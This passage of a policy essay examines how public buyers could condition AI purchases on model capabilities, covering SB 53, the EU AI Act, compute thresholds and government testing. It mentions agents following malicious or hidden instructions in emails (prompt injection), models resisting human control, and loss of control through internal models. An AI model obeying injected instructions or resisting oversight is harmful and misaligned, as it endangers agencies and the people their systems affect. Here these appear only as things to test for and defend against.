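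California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, counting later fine-tuning. They must publish a report on each such model when they release it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks and explain how they decide that a model's abilities have become dangerous. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office and send it summaries of the risks from using models inside the company.

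| Law | What triggers it | Who gets the evidence | What a public buyer gets without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Ability to perform many distinct tasks | The AI Office on request; companies that build on the model | A public summary of the training content |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Presumption above 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | The AI Office | Whatever else the developer publishes |
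| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | The public; the state emergency office for incidents and internal use | The same published reports as everyone else |

Both laws would improve purchasing in any country where officials read the published reports, but neither makes a sale to a public body depend on what the reports contain.

### What a computation threshold misses

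Lawmakers like computation thresholds partly because a developer can't improve the number by preparing the model for a test. But the number is useful only as long as it tracks ability. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes the later stages of training.

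SB 53's report on each new frontier model would therefore not be compulsory for most of those releases, though it could be for the largest. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's biggest models probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations. If so, Anthropic would still have the duties that apply to the company rather than to individual models. The EU's presumption has a lower threshold, so it also covers models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, but Anthropic didn't reveal how many of its models fall below both thresholds.

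*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs can miss capable models. He said it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic called the figure a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers, a threshold it expects would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. McCandlish also wants rules to account for what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

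A lower threshold would help for a while. But if developers halved the computation needed for a given level of ability every year, after four years they could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations with about 6 × 10²⁴, which is also below the EU's presumption threshold. Any fixed threshold needs regular revision, and SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to start recommending updates to its definitions by 1 January 2027.

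A more basic problem is that public buyers can't check the figure. IT之家 reports that laboratories usually keep their training computation secret for competitive reasons. A buyer can ask the vendor, but a vendor that resells another company's model may not know it either.

Developers have proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that loss can forecast a model's strength but takes no account of the second stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. This is a serious gap for an agency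 buying an AI agent, because two models with the same loss could differ greatly as agents.

Direct tests of ability avoid these problems but have others. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from METR, reports that the capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Once models solve nearly every task in a test, their scores no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. A contract that named a particular test and pass mark could be out of date before its first renewal.

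### Government tests and the decision to buy

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and Britain's AISI both test frontier models, sometimes before release. They can hire specialists whom an ordinary agency can't, and developers have given them access that no customer gets. Some of their results are directly relevant to purchases, including the upgrade in Purchase C. In 2025, CAISI found that agents built on the most secure model it tested from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American frontier models.

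However, M-26-04 doesn't require a vendor to pass a test by CAISI, or an agency to check for one. GSA's clause lets the government test an LLM but doesn't make the contract award depend on the result. In Britain, Note 017 doesn't mention AISI's findings. It would be sensible for officials to consult the published results, but these rules don't require it.

The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan covers purchasing guidelines, model evaluations and national security assessments, according to the summary in *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy. But the plan didn't tie purchasing to the evaluations. The condition it proposed for buying from frontier LLM developers concerned objectivity and political bias, which became the subject of M-26-04.

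Linking government testing to procurement calls for caution. Developers have shared unreleased models with government testers partly because a bad result leads to a private conversation and a repair. If a bad result also lost them federal sales, they might share less, or later. This matters less if sharing isn't really optional. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a proposed system of approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". If the government already checks models before release, passing the results to the agencies that buy them would add little burden for developers.

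### Auditors, bills and Chinese models

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the dates the companies agreed to in December. By 31 December 2026, each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

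None of these commitments mentions federal contracts or sets a deadline for finishing the audits. A buyer signing a contract in early 2027 may therefore be able to learn who the auditor is but not what it found. Microsoft, which supplies much of the office software that governments use, isn't among the six. If it sells a product built on OpenAI's model, an audit of OpenAI might cover the model but not what Microsoft added.

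Agencies could still use the Accord by asking for the audit report in a solicitation or requiring a vendor to deliver it once it exists. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. Contract terms could make the framework partly binding without an act of Congress, at least for companies that want federal business.

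Members of Congress have proposed to regulate developers directly. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

| Bill | Who would test | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, before a model is used internally or released | Set safety standards; allow limits on how fast capabilities grow; make developers liable for unintended actions against third parties |
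| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Require approval before the release of an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Set no binding federal safety standards |

The original FRONTIER Act, from July, set duties that varied with the developer's size and included model cards, audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Another House bill that month would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors were responding to an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving an OpenAI model.

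The three main bills regulate developers, not purchases, but if one passed, a purchasing official could ask for a test result or an approval instead of judging the model without help. This would be the biggest improvement available to buyers. None of the bills is law yet, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. An agency that signs a three-year contract now may be halfway through it before any of those results or approvals exist.

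The proposal that would affect purchasing most directly is based on a model's origin rather than its capability. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models and recommended barring them from federal contract work. CAISI's results on DeepSeek give some support for treating particular Chinese models with suspicion. But a ban based on origin would exclude a weak Chinese model that sorts mail and allow an American one that can attack a network, so officials would still need a separate way to judge capability.

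### How much can a large customer demand?

The case for using procurement to control capabilities rests partly on history. In 1993, President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star efficiency standard. Manufacturers didn't want to make separate product lines for the government and other buyers, so meeting the standard soon became normal. A frontier developer has a similar reason to avoid maintaining a special model for one customer. If GSA required independent tests of a model's cyber capabilities, the results and any fixes could benefit every other buyer of that model. Contract terms also take effect much faster than statutes.

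The comparison makes AI purchasing look more promising than it is, because AI buyers would be requiring compliance with a standard that researchers are still working out. An engineer, by contrast, can measure an idle computer's electricity use in a few minutes, and everyone will agree on the answer.

The small value of government contracts also limits how much influence these rules have over developers. Anthropic's defence agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 2% of the company's annualized revenue in August 2025, which was more than $5 billion. Other federal contracts would raise that share, but private sales have grown since then, making a government customer easier to lose. Some contracts bring in almost nothing. Under agreements that GSA announced in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies a year's access for $1, and Google charged 47 cents per agency.

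Officials gain little leverage from threatening to withhold payment when a product costs a dollar. But companies offer such low prices only to customers they consider important. They may want the prestige, later full-price contracts or the chance to make their system the one civil servants know best. GSA could have asked for test results in return, and the best time to ask was before thousands of staff came to depend on the product.

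Vendors can also refuse the government's terms, as Anthropic did when the Defense Department wanted the company to remove its limits. A capability condition depends on the government wanting one, and an election can change that.

Procurement rules give a government no control over a model that isn't for sale. Developers use their best models internally, sometimes for months, before any customer sees them. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, discusses an unreleased "Model 2" that scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. By November, Anthropic had another internal model well ahead of its best public one, according to the Chinese AI outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

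Loss of control could begin there, because these models help to build their successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. A purchasing contract could require a vendor to carry out such a plan. That would be indirect, though, and the SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use address the problem much better. Purchasing conditions are more useful for risks that begin when a public body gives a model access to its systems.

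### What a capability condition would need

Developers have already worked out part of the method. In their safety frameworks, some name dangerous abilities in advance and decide what they will do if a model reaches them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. One way to test for this is to have novices attempt a simulated part of the task, some with the model and some without, and compare how often they succeed. The comparison matters because a model that only repeats what novices can easily find elsewhere adds little danger.

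A purchasing condition built on this method would need several parts:

1. **A cheap first screen.** The vendor names the underlying model and states whether its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A central testing body can add smaller models that perform unusually well.
2. **A short list of abilities.** For most agencies, cyberattacks and resistance to human control matter most. The testing body sets the levels of concern before it sees the results.
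3. **Tests by someone other than the vendor.** Testers need the model with its filters off as well as on, and with the tools an agent would have. Otherwise they could mistake a good filter for a weak model.
4. **A consequence for each level.** A model with strong cyber skills might have to run on a separate network, with full logs and no power to change its own permissions. Without this step the test is just another document.
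5. **A new check when something changes.** Both a new version of the model and a new set of permissions should trigger it.
6. **A duty that reaches the developer.** A vendor that builds on another company's model has to secure the developer's cooperation before it bids.
7. **A rule for uncertain results.** If a test can no longer tell strong models apart, the agency should apply the stricter precautions until a better test exists.

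CAISI or AISI could test each model once and share the resulting level with every agency. Most buyers would then not need to see secret details about weapons or training methods. Small vendors could rely on the result for the model underneath their product. Testers could examine open-weight models even if the developer refused to help, since anyone can download the weights.

For Purchase C, the condition would apply from the first day. The agency would look up the model's level, find that it has strong cyber skills and keep the chatbot away from sensitive systems. When the agency proposed the upgrade, the new permissions would trigger a second check. Testers could send the agent emails with hidden instructions and see whether it followed them. The agency could then require approval for each outgoing message or refuse to connect the email system. M-25-21 might require some of this too, but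 only if officials concluded that the agent's work was high-impact.

Agencies would also have to check some harmless products. The writing assistant in Purchase A may run on the same frontier model, so a department that only wants help with letters would have to look up the model's level. This takes minutes, so it seems tolerable if the stricter precautions depend on what the assistant can access. The fraud model in Purchase B would pass every test on the list, because a program that only scores claims can't attack a network, and the calculator in Purchase D wouldn't be screened at all. Either could still wrongly stop a family's benefits, so agencies would also need the duties based on use.
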